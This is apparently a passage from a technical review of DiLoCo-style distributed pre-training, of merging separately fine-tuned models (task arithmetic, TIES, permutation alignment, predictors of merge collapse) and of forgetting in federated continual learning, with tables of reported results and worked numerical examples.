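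*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the replicas' outer gradients, the changes they make between synchronizations, are almost at right angles to each other. The average of eight such changes is only about 35% as long as each of them, so plain averaging makes little progress per round. The part of the change that the replicas share survives averaging and tends to recur, so momentum can build it up over successive rounds. This probably explains much of momentum's advantage over plain averaging. Momentum can't remove the bias that conflicting data cause, but replicas with similar data have little of that bias.

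The momentum step helps even when there are no multiple replicas to reconcile. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, applied it to a single replica every 30 steps and got a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size they tried. Comparing DiLoCo with ordinary training therefore understates how much splitting the work raises the loss, because DiLoCo also has the better optimizer.

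### Loss compared with synchronized training

In the original DiLoCo experiment, a model of 150 million parameters first trained normally on web text for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then trained for 64,000 steps each, synchronizing every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Fully synchronized training with a very large batch, using the same computation and number of steps, reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Using the same computation for eight times as many ordinary steps, one after another, was slower but made more efficient use of the data, reaching 14.72.

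Each extra replica in that study added computation and data, so adding replicas improved the model at first. Perplexity fell to 14.91 with 16 replicas and was 14.96 with 64. Charles and colleagues instead fixed the total text at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter and divided it among the replicas. The table gives the change in loss, relative to synchronized training, when the replicas synchronize every 30 steps.

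| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Measured against DiLoCo with one replica, eight replicas cost 1.5% at 2.4 billion parameters instead of 1.1%.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to synchronized training as models grow. Their results up to 2.4 billion parameters support this for every number of replicas, but the evidence for larger models is weaker. With four replicas, the gap stopped shrinking, and DiLoCo's loss was 0.26% higher than synchronized training's at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. The curve they fitted to the smaller four-replica models predicted that DiLoCo's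 loss would be about 0.3% lower at 10 billion. They extrapolated the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, which may explain the difference.

### Longer intervals

Douillard and colleagues varied the interval from 50 to 2,000 steps. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, with a twentieth of the communication. In a later study, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas and tuned it separately for each interval:

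| Steps between averages | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.950 | 2.957 | 2.976 | 3.008 |

Lengthening the interval from 30 to 240 steps raises perplexity by about 6%, twice the increase in the first study, even though the interval changed much less. The difference is probably due to the training budgets. Horoi and colleagues' model trained for about 6,800 steps, so an interval of 240 left only 28 rounds. The earlier model still had 64 rounds at an interval of 1,000, and it started from a pretrained model. The effect of a given number of local steps therefore varies between training setups. Charles and colleagues also found that longer intervals did less harm to larger models.

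### More replicas

Horoi and colleagues, who developed IsoLoCo, increased the number of replicas to 128, again with a fixed total budget and an interval of 30. The table gives the 178-million-parameter model's change in loss relative to synchronized training.

| Replicas | Averaging without momentum | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2% | −0.4% | −1.4% |
| 8 | +3.8% | +2.4% | +0.3% |
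| 32 | +10.3% | +6.8% | +3.9% |
| 128 | +25.0% | +16.5% | +9.7% |

A 16.5% increase in loss is large, since it raises perplexity by 61%. The number of replicas thus limits DiLoCo far more than the synchronization interval does, at least for small models.

IsoLoCo came out of a test in which Horoi and colleagues replaced plain averaging with five methods for merging separately fine-tuned models, using eight replicas and no momentum. TIES and DARE, which drop part of each replica's change, came close to plain averaging only when they dropped very little. The best method, Iso-C, lowered the loss from 2.990 to 2.929. It treats the average change in each weight matrix as a sum of separate patterns and gives every pattern the same strength. IsoLoCo adds momentum to Iso-C. Weakening only the few strongest patterns gave almost the same loss as the full method, 2.894 against 2.889, so most of IsoLoCo's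 gain came from that step.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the opposite result, that Iso-C did worse than plain averaging. It suggests that merging methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time on different data, whereas its own replicas exchange part of their weights at almost every step. It replaces plain averaging with a method that averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately, so that the result isn't shorter than the changes it combines. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the word embeddings raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. Both remedies change the size of the combined update, so at least part of the damage from many replicas seems to come from badly scaled averages.

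The effect of averaging also depends on the optimizer each replica uses. With plain gradient descent, averaging after a single local step gives the same result as synchronized training. This isn't true of AdamW, whose first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient. Suppose two replicas have gradients of 4 and −1 for the same weight. Synchronized training averages them to 1.5 and lowers the weight by a full step. Separate replicas take full steps in opposite directions, so the averaged weight doesn't change. This error can appear at the first step even when the replicas have the same starting weights and identically distributed data, as Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, so client drift can't be its cause.

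Dividing a fixed batch among more replicas also makes each replica's gradients noisier. Belilovsky and colleagues recommend that AdamW's running average of squared gradients cover a fixed number of tokens rather than steps. They also favour optimizers that spread the noise evenly over all directions, because this minimizes the noise in the noisiest direction for a given total amount of noise. Two such optimizers, SOAP and SPlus, reduced the performance loss relative to synchronized training by up to 6% at 96 replicas.

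Muon, another optimizer, evens out the patterns in each local update, much as IsoLoCo does for the averaged update. Horoi and colleagues' comparisons imply that DiLoCo with Muon as the inner optimizer had a loss of about 3.18 at 128 replicas, compared with 3.355 with AdamW. Using Muon and IsoLoCo together lowered the loss to about 3.13. None of these methods matched synchronized training at 128 replicas.

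### Late and missing replicas

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but all the clusters still send their full weights at the same moment. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lowers this peak in traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. The clusters also keep training while a fragment is in transit and use the averaged version when it arrives a few steps later.

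Clusters that synchronize rarely still have to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken cluster can delay them all. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this because its synchronizer doesn't wait for every cluster. Each replica, called a learner, sends and receives one of 24 fragments of the model at each step, and the synchronizer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

Google's researchers tested Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures, assuming 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for synchronized training that continued without the failed chips. Under these failures, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 with synchronized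 training. Decoupled DiLoCo also matched synchronized training without simulated failures at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

Quality fell when the synchronizer never waited for learners. On a mixture of faster and slower chips, it often received a fragment from only one learner at a time, and the model scored 51.4 on text and 25.7 on images, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when the synchronizer waited for all eight. A short wait of at most about one step raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0. Training can tolerate some delay, but each average evidently needs to include contributions from several learners.

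Clusters can also compress what they send. Reducing the numbers in the outer gradients from 16 bits to 4 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.09%, but reducing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo, a 2025 method by Sarfi and colleagues, sends only the largest entries of each update. Douillard and colleagues had already found that removing half the entries raised perplexity by 0.39%.

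Covenant-72B appears to be the largest published model trained with this family of methods, with 72 billion parameters compared with 12 billion for Google's model. Lidin and colleagues trained it over the internet in 2026 with participants who didn't need to trust each other, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists it among DiLoCo's variants. Charles and colleagues only simulated the network load for Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. In their simulation, keeping the chips busy half the time would take 126.5 gigabits per second with synchronized training and 2 gigabits per second with DiLoCo synchronizing every 100 steps.

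### Differences that appear after fine-tuning

Most of these studies compare loss on held-out text, but two models with the same loss could differ in ways that matter later, such as how well they learn to answer questions. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* tested this with nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of training a chatbot. The paper compared three versions of a 550-million-parameter model. The first used synchronized training throughout. The second used DiLoCo throughout, with eight replicas and an interval of 100 during pretraining. The third, called the hybrid, used DiLoCo for pretraining and synchronized training afterwards.

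| Test after fine-tuning | Synchronized | DiLoCo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

The first two tests are multiple-choice, and random guessing would score about 25%. So both models pretrained with DiLoCo did no better than chance, and returning to synchronized training didn't help. The study attributes this to an irreversible drift in the model's internal representations.

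But the models were not equal after pretraining. DiLoCo's measured loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher, although the study's conclusion describes the losses as matching. Its score on a set of pretraining benchmarks was 0.179 against 0.207. The gap in loss is large. In Charles and colleagues' experiments, using eight replicas raised the loss of a model of the same size by only 0.045, while shrinking a synchronized model from 550 to 335 million parameters raised loss by 0.13. The longer interval is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap, since going from 30 to 120 steps increased the loss of Horoi and colleagues' smaller model by 0.026. The nanochat run may have had unsuitable settings.

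The study did not measure damage to the model's representations directly, and a generally weaker model could fail to learn the multiple-choice tasks without any such damage. A better control would be a synchronized model stopped at the same, higher loss and fine-tuned in the same way. The experiment shows that later training may not repair a bad pretraining run, but it does not show that a model can be damaged even when its loss matches that of a synchronized model.

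Google's researchers made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning their 5-billion-parameter models, whose scores after pretraining were nearly equal.

| Test after fine-tuning | Synchronized | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

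Neither DiLoCo model's scores collapsed, but both models scored about 3 points lower than the baseline on MMLU-Pro and higher on arithmetic. The two DiLoCo models also differ from each other by almost 7 points on GSM8K, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not whether the models refuse harmful requests or answer honestly.

### One dataset and one objective

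DiLoCo's replicas differ much less than the clients in most federated experiments. Horoi and colleagues note that the replicas usually train on separate subsets of one dataset and with the same objective, predicting the next token.

Douillard and colleagues used skewed data by default. They clustered the text by its features in a pretrained model and gave each replica one cluster. The replicas' outer gradients were less alike than with random portions, and training was slower at first, but the final perplexity with eight replicas was 15.02, compared with 15.08 for random portions. This is good evidence that replicas can specialize in different kinds of text for hundreds of steps without harming the shared model.

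However, these differences are mostly compatible. A replica trained on recipes and one trained on court judgments rarely get the same opening words with different continuations, and the surrounding text usually shows which kind of document it is. The experiment did not give replicas opposite answers to the same question or reward them for different outcomes. Replicas also normally trained alone for at most 2,000 steps before receiving the shared weights again. When Douillard and colleagues blocked each replica's synchronization with probability one half, so that some trained alone for several rounds, perplexity on the skewed data rose by 2.1%.

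## Merging models after separate training

DiLoCo's replicas synchronize their weights at least every few thousand steps, but many other models never synchronize. Developers download a published language model, fine-tune it separately for mathematics, programming or medicine, and release the specialized models. Model merging combines the weights of these models into one model without further training. It resembles a single round of Federated Averaging with a very large number of local steps.

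### The line between two models

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two networks with the same architecture. The straight line between them consists of the models

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

and plain averaging picks its midpoint. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the loss of the worse endpoint. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is zero or very small. Some other papers subtract the mean of the endpoint losses instead. That makes the barrier positive whenever the endpoints differ, even if the loss changes steadily from one to the other.

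A low barrier rules out a collapse, but it doesn't mean that the merge has worked. Suppose two specialists each have a loss of 0 on their own task and 4 on the other's, so each has a joint (average) loss of 2. A merged model with a loss of 2 on each task has no barrier, although it does much worse than each specialist on that specialist's own task.

Networks that start from different random weights usually have a high barrier between them because their hidden units are in different orders. With a common pretrained ancestor, each unit begins with the same role in both copies, and fine-tuning seldom changes the weights enough to rearrange the units. The short distance between the copies also helps. If the curvature along the line is never more than $L$, then

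$$F\!\left(\tfrac12(\theta_A+\theta_B)\right)\le\tfrac12\big(F(\theta_A)+F(\theta_B)\big)+\tfrac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_A-\theta_B\|^2$$

Training with a step size of 0.01 tends to produce a curvature of about 200. At that curvature, the last term of the bound is 0.25 for models that are 0.1 apart but 25 for models that are 1 apart, so the bound guarantees little unless the models are very close.

The models' common ancestor doesn't have to be pretrained. McMahan and colleagues found that digit-recognition networks averaged well when they started from the same random initialization, but badly when they started from different ones. A common ancestor isn't always enough, though. Zhu and colleagues trained CLIP models separately from a shared starting point, and the averaged model performed poorly.

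### Ways to combine the weights

The simplest way to merge $K$ models is to average their parameters, $\frac1K\sum_k\theta_k$. Wortsman and colleagues called such an average a model soup in 2022. They found that averaging models fine-tuned with different settings improved accuracy and robustness, according to *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026). A greedy soup adds one model at a time and keeps it only if it improves the merged model's score on held-out data.

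For specialists in different tasks, averaging also dilutes what each has learned. Write $\theta_0$ for the common ancestor and $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_0$ for the change that specialist $k$ made, its task vector. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the ancestor with an adjustable strength $\lambda$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_k\tau_k$$

Setting $\lambda=1/K$ gives plain averaging, so merging eight models keeps only an eighth of each model's change. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more of each model's change but also adds more of the other models' changes.

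A short calculation shows when those other changes do harm. With two specialists and $\lambda=1$, the merged weights are $\theta_A+\tau_B$. If specialist A is at a minimum of its own loss, and that loss is roughly quadratic nearby, adding B's change raises it by about

$$\tfrac12\,\tau_B^{T}H_A\,\tau_B$$

where $H_A$ is the Hessian of A's loss. B's change is therefore harmless to A if it moves the weights only in directions where A's loss is flat. Doubling its size quadruples the harm. Merging combines what both models learned only if this interference is small for A and for B.

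Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022, takes sensitivity into account by averaging each weight $i$ separately:

$$\theta(i)=\frac{\sum_k \mathcal{F}_k(i)\,\theta_k(i)}{\sum_k \mathcal{F}_k(i)}$$

The Fisher information $\mathcal{F}_k(i)$ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of model $k$'s answers with respect to that weight. Near a minimum it approximates the curvature of the loss, so in the two-client example Fisher merging would give exactly the joint optimum. But this method ignores interactions between weights. In Patel's example with two weights, the second weight is 0 at both client optima and ⅓ at the joint optimum, so no weight-by-weight average can reach it.

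TIES deals with conflicting changes differently. It first trims each task vector, setting its smallest entries to zero, which gives $\hat\tau_k$. For each weight it then adds up the trimmed changes and takes the sign of the total as the elected sign. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign:

$$\tau(i)=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k\in S_i}\hat\tau_k(i),\qquad S_i=\Big\{k:\operatorname{sign}\hat\tau_k(i)=\operatorname{sign}\sum_j\hat\tau_j(i)\Big\}$$

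Suppose two specialists have changed three weights, and trimming removes the smallest change from each:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Change in B | 2 | −4 | 0.1 |
| Plain average | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Trimming and sign election | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Averaging almost cancels the changes to weight 2, while TIES keeps all of A's change and discards B's. Which is better depends on how much B's change matters for its task. If each specialist's loss is half the squared distance from its optimal value, averaging puts the merged weight 4.5 from both optimal values, for a total loss of 20.25. TIES gives A no loss and B a loss of 40.5. If B's task doesn't depend on weight 2 at all, averaging gives A a loss of about 10 and TIES gives neither model any loss. Sign election therefore helps when one of two opposite changes was incidental, but when both matter,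 it still discards one of them.

### Aligning hidden units

These formulas all assume that a given weight has the same role in every model. For models without a common ancestor, the hidden units have to be put in matching order first. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then replacing the weights on either side of a hidden layer by

$$W_l\to PW_l,\qquad W_{l+1}\to W_{l+1}P^{T}$$

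reorders the layer's units without changing the network's function. Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method by Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for the permutations that make models most alike. To merge several models, it picks one at random, averages the others, and reorders the chosen model's units, layer by layer, to match that average as well as possible. It repeats this until the orderings stop changing. For the two small networks with swapped units whose weights averaged to $-2x$, one swap makes their weights identical, and the average computes $x$ again.

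Alignment doesn't always remove the barrier. Song and Zheng describe work in which an averaged network's activations still had the wrong statistics after alignment, and rescaling them lowered the barrier further.

*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) applied alignment to robot policies, which here are neural networks that turn what a robot senses into movements. Each robot in a fleet could learn from its own recordings and share only its weights, which take up megabytes, whereas collecting all the recordings might mean transmitting terabytes a day. Some of the policies were recurrent networks, whose hidden units also feed into the same layer at the next time step. Reordering the units in such a layer therefore means reordering both the rows and the columns of its recurrent weight matrix, which changes $W$ to $PWP^{-1}$, where $P$ is the permutation matrix.

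Fleet-Merge, a method from Wang and colleagues, repeatedly averages the aligned policies and adjusts each robot's permutation using that robot's own data, so the data never leaves the robot. They tested it on simulated tasks such as hammering and turning a wrench, using five datasets that mixed the tasks in different proportions. After a single merge at the end of training, Fleet-Merge did better than plain averaging and Git Re-Basin at every level of skew. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with by more than 50%.

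They also obtained one policy for all 50 tasks in Meta-World, a standard robotics benchmark, but they merged repeatedly during training, as in Federated Averaging. This result therefore doesn't show that 50 separately trained policies can be combined at the end. The robots' observations also indicated which task they faced, so the different behaviors they learned were compatible. A fleet in which the same scene required different actions from different robots would be a harder test.

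### More models, larger models and longer training

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how merged models improve as more specialist models are added, using base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and nine subject areas. About 85% of the achievable reduction in loss came from the first five specialists and 90% from the first six. With nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the largest. The paper concludes that larger models are easier to merge. The more relevant evidence for this is that they need fewer specialists to get close to their best merged loss. The paper also counts their lower loss as evidence, but larger models usually have a lower loss even without merging.

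The base model also affects how well specialists merge. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) compared Google's PaLM-2 with a version already trained to follow instructions, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. Specialists built on the instruction-tuned version always merged better, and the advantage grew with the number of specialists.

Larger models can look worse when merged models are compared with the specialists themselves. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight specialists in short language tasks. With plain averaging, the merged Qwen2.5 models lost 13.7% of the specialists' accuracy at 3 billion parameters, 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion. Most of the increase came from WNLI, a small yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to. Without WNLI, the losses are 8.8%,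 9.2% and 9.6%, so size made little difference.

On WNLI, accuracy at 14 billion parameters fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The merged model must have been systematically wrong, perhaps because training on another task had led it to answer the opposite way.

Fine-tuning models for longer usually makes each one better at its own task, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model produced by merging them. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image models on eight tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps. From step 256 to step 2,048, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, while the accuracy of models merged with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE fell by about 3 points. For a language model with seven tasks, the fine-tuned models improved by 3.7 points and the TIES merge lost 4.5. Horoi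 and colleagues found that in later training the models mostly memorized a few difficult examples, which the merged model then got wrong.

In these fully fine-tuned models, plain averaging was the only method that didn't get worse, though its results were generally lower. Kozodoi and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Qwen 3.5 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) for up to five times the training length that gave the best validation loss. At five times that length, plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points. TIES did best at 1.5 to 5 times that length, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it had at the length with the best validation loss.

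They suggest that trimming and sign election remove the noise that overtraining adds. The studies also differ in model, adapter size and learning-rate schedule, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. In Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, the barrier between specialists grew throughout training and reached almost 0.35. They call this moderate, but for a language model it raises perplexity by about 40%.

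### Predicting a failed merge

The most obvious warning sign, specialists changing the same weights in opposite directions, is a poor predictor of how well they merge. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight 3-billion-parameter specialists and compared the losses with four measures of conflict between task vectors, including the share of opposite signs. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

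The distance between the specialists' hidden states (their internal activations on the same inputs) was a significant predictor for four of the five merging methods. Cao and colleagues measured it in the last layer on five examples per task. In one group of eight tasks, replacing the task rated most difficult by this measure reduced the worst loss from 71% to below 20%.

If two specialist models' hidden states are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the hidden states of any merged model must be at least $\Delta/2$ from those of at least one specialist. Merging therefore changes the internal representation, but it doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since a later layer may be unaffected by the difference.

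Cao and colleagues also conclude that the tasks, not the merging method, determine whether a merge collapses. Their results don't support a claim that strong, since on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, DARE lost 57% and plain averaging lost 17%.

*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of pairs, used specialists in 20 image-classification tasks, which gave 190 pairs. It combined 28 measurements to predict the merged model's accuracy and tested the predictor on pairs that included a task not used to fit it. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the network and the merging method, so the predictor explained between a fifth and half of the variation. The most consistent sign of failure was a large distance between the two models' loss gradients. The other measurements that mattered varied with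 the merging method.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a statistic of the weights that does predict collapse. They rescale the task vectors to the same length, compute the variance of the specialists' changes at each weight and average it to get $I$. Their score for a merge of $K$ models is

$$c\sqrt{I/K}$$

where $c$ is the factor by which the merge multiplies the average change. In 22 merges, a threshold on this score flagged five of the seven that badly damaged the model and none of the 15 harmless ones. In 14 cases they fixed their prediction before testing the merge, and 12 predictions were correct. The other two were destructive merges that they had predicted would be harmless.

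The variance measures disagreement, but it also grows with the size of the changes. Lee and colleagues report that the total size of the changes separated the two groups about as well, while the share of opposite signs differed in the opposite direction from the one expected. The score may therefore mainly detect specialists that have moved far from their ancestor. This would also explain why the result seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. The scores in the 22 merges differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so the size of the changes can outweigh other factors there. Among specialists with changes of similar size, each task's sensitivity to the other's changes probably matters more, and hidden states and gradients provide some information about that sensitivity.

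Lee and colleagues continued training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. The score grew roughly as the square root of the amount of text, and merging the copies was still harmless after each had trained on a billion tokens. They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for up to another billion tokens. Each copy improved in its own field, but the merged model scored 35.8 on a set of general tests, compared with 56.1 for the original model.

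A merge counts as harmless here if the merged model scores no more than one point below its ancestor, which is a modest standard. Of the 15 harmless merges, four gained more than a point and 11 ended within a point of the ancestor's score. Some of the 11 hardly changed the ancestor. By default $c$ is $1/K$, so a merge of eight specialists applies only an eighth of their average change.

The same problem affects PRISM, a remedy proposed by Lee and colleagues that removes most of the average change. Averaging two 7-billion-parameter models, one specialized in mathematics and the other in programming, lowered the general score from the ancestor's 68.0 to 49.5. Merging them with TIES gave 61.1, and PRISM gave 67.8. But the change that PRISM kept was only 2.2% as long as the average change, and shrinking the whole average change to that length gave 68.1. PRISM did preserve some programming skill,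 scoring 65.9% on one test compared with the ancestor's 62.8%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored 30.2%, far below the mathematics specialist's 53.6%.

Another proposal treats mergeability as a property of a single specialist. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (*Will it Merge?*, 2026) trained separate adapters to correct a language model's answers to individual factual questions, then merged each successful adapter with random others. Corrections survived merging more often when the original model had given the right answer almost as high a probability as the wrong answer it ranked first. The most robust corrections survived equally well whichever group of adapters they were merged with.

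Zhou and colleagues dispute that mergeability is a property of a single model, because their results depended on the partner model and the merging method. Both findings may be correct in their own settings. Adapters for unrelated facts affect each other mostly like random noise, and a correction with a large margin can withstand that noise whichever adapter it comes from. Models specialized for whole tasks are more likely to change something that a particular partner depends on.

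### Routing and training on pooled data

A developer can also keep the specialists separate, so that their weights can't interfere, and use a router to send each request to one of them. In Cao and colleagues' test with 14-billion-parameter models, the eight specialists had an average accuracy of 91.3% on their own tasks, compared with 74.7% for the model made by simply averaging their weights. A router that always recognized the task would keep the 91.3%, but in practice it would sometimes choose wrongly, and a request that needs two specialists' skills might suit neither.

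Routing also requires storing every model. At two bytes per parameter, ten models with 7 billion parameters each take up 140 gigabytes, while a merged model takes up 14. The difference is much smaller if the specialists are adapters on one shared base model. The main advantage of a merged model is that it takes no more memory or compute to run than a single specialist.

Training one model on all the data avoids the errors of averaging, and Wang and colleagues use it as the upper limit for their merged robot policies. However, it requires access to the data and enough computing power to train again. Merging takes less computing power, so a developer can try it first, test the merged model on every specialist's task, and retrain only if it fails. Policies merged with Fleet-Merge were also better starting points than plain averages for further training on a small new dataset.

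If the specialists have learned conflicting answers, routing can preserve both, but the router needs some way to tell which answer a user wants.

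## Forgetting when clients meet different task sequences

In the experiments described so far, each client's data stayed the same throughout training. Real data often changes, as when a self-driving car has to learn new types of vehicle. A neural network that trains only on new data usually gets worse at what it learned before, which researchers call forgetting. In federated continual learning, each client learns a sequence of tasks, and its model can lose an old skill through its own later training or through averaging with other clients' models.

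In most experiments a task is a set of classes, such as ten of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and a client can't go back to a task's data after moving on. Clients may all learn the tasks in the same order, or each may have its own. *Federated Learning with New Knowledge* (2024) calls the second setting asynchronous, but other papers use that word for clients that change tasks at different times. Shenaj, Toldo and colleagues (2023) vary both order and timing in *Asynchronous Federated Continual Learning*, in tests with 50 to 500 clients.

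### Measuring forgetting

Write $a_{t,i}$ for a model's accuracy on task $i$ after it has trained on task $t$. Forgetting of a task is the best past accuracy minus the final accuracy. Dai, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Buffer-based Gradient Projection for Continual Federated Learning*, average it over all tasks before the last, task $T$:

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j<T}\,a_{j,i}-a_{T,i}\Big)$$

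Forgetting is the drop in a model's accuracy on a task from its earlier best, so a fall from 90% to 60% counts as 30 percentage points of forgetting. The figure means little without the final accuracy, because a model that never scored above 60% and still scores 60% has zero forgetting. The same subtraction works for other measured behaviour, such as how often a language model refuses harmful requests.

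Forgetting at a client and forgetting in the shared model are separate quantities. Client forgetting compares a client's own model before and after it trains on something else. Shared-model forgetting compares the averaged model at two times, and it can be small even when every client forgets a great deal.

Scores also depend on how the model is tested. Dai and colleagues had ten clients move through the same tasks together, using plain Federated Averaging. They tested the final shared model on all tasks, first making it choose among all classes and then telling it which task each picture came from. The second column below gives the score of a model that is perfect on the last task and always wrong on the others.

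| Tasks | Last task only | Choosing among all classes | Told the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 tasks of 5 classes | 50% | 43.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks of 2 classes | 20% | 17.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks of 20 classes | 20% | 16.5% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks of 10 classes | 10% | 8.8% | 47.7% |

On the stricter test, the models had forgotten almost everything except the last task. But when told which task an example came from, they did much better than guessing, which would give an accuracy between 5% and 50% depending on the number of classes. The models could still partly tell the old classes apart, although they rarely chose them over recent ones.

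### Forgetting across clients and over time

*Federated Continual Learning via Knowledge Fusion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. Temporal forgetting happens when training on a new task overwrites weights that an old task needs, and spatial forgetting happens when averaging overwrites weights that one client's task needs. Both happen because a client has access to neither its own past data nor other clients' present data. Spatial forgetting can make temporal forgetting worse, because each client starts its next task from the averaged model.

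A schedule for two clients shows how the two kinds interact. Suppose there are two tasks, A and B, and two training phases, each ending with averaging. Assume that a replica just trained on one task scores 90% on it and 20% on the other. Assume also that averaging two replicas just trained on the same task leaves these scores unchanged, while averaging one just trained on A with one just trained on B gives 70% on both tasks.

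| Timetable | Average after phase 1 | Average after phase 2 | Forgetting of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clients: A, then B | A 90%, B 20% | A 20%, B 90% | 70 points |
| Client 1: A, then B. Client 2: B, then A | A 70%, B 70% | A 70%, B 70% | none |

If both clients stop training on A at the same time, nothing preserves it in the averaged model. When they take the tasks in opposite orders, each client trains on the task the other has left, which preserves that task in the average. Client 1's own model scores 20% on A just before the last averaging with either ordering, so client 1 forgets just as much and the opposite orders benefit only the shared model.

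The benefit of opposite orders depends on the assumed 70% accuracy. The common order ends with a mean accuracy of 55% over the two tasks, so if averaging unlike replicas gave only 40% on each task, opposite orders would do worse overall while still showing no forgetting. Opposite orders therefore replace temporal forgetting with spatial forgetting. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with one class per client suggests that this can be worthwhile, because their averaged model scored 44%, while a model that recognized only one of the ten classes would have scored 10%.

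For different task orders to protect an old task, some client must also still be training on it. If both clients move on to a third task, they forget both A and B, whatever order they learned them in. With ten tasks in random order, the chance that at least one client is training on a given task at a given time is 41% for five clients and over 99% for 50. Different orders should therefore protect old tasks better in large groups.

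### Experiments on task order and timing

Yang and colleagues measured temporal and spatial forgetting in Federated Averaging with three clients, each trained on three tasks from CIFAR-100. The clients averaged their models after each task. Temporal retention is the accuracy of a client's model on its first task after learning a later task, divided by its accuracy on the first task just after learning it. Spatial retention is the averaged model's accuracy on a client's current test data, divided by the accuracy of the client's own model on the same data before averaging.

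Yang and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of four ways to divide the data between clients and three ways to divide it between tasks. When clients and tasks all had the same mix of classes, there was no forgetting, and later training improved accuracy on the first task. When every task brought new classes, temporal retention fell to zero. Spatial retention was highest when the clients had the same classes in equal numbers and lowest when they had no classes in common. They conclude that differences between clients cause spatial forgetting and differences between tasks cause temporal forgetting.

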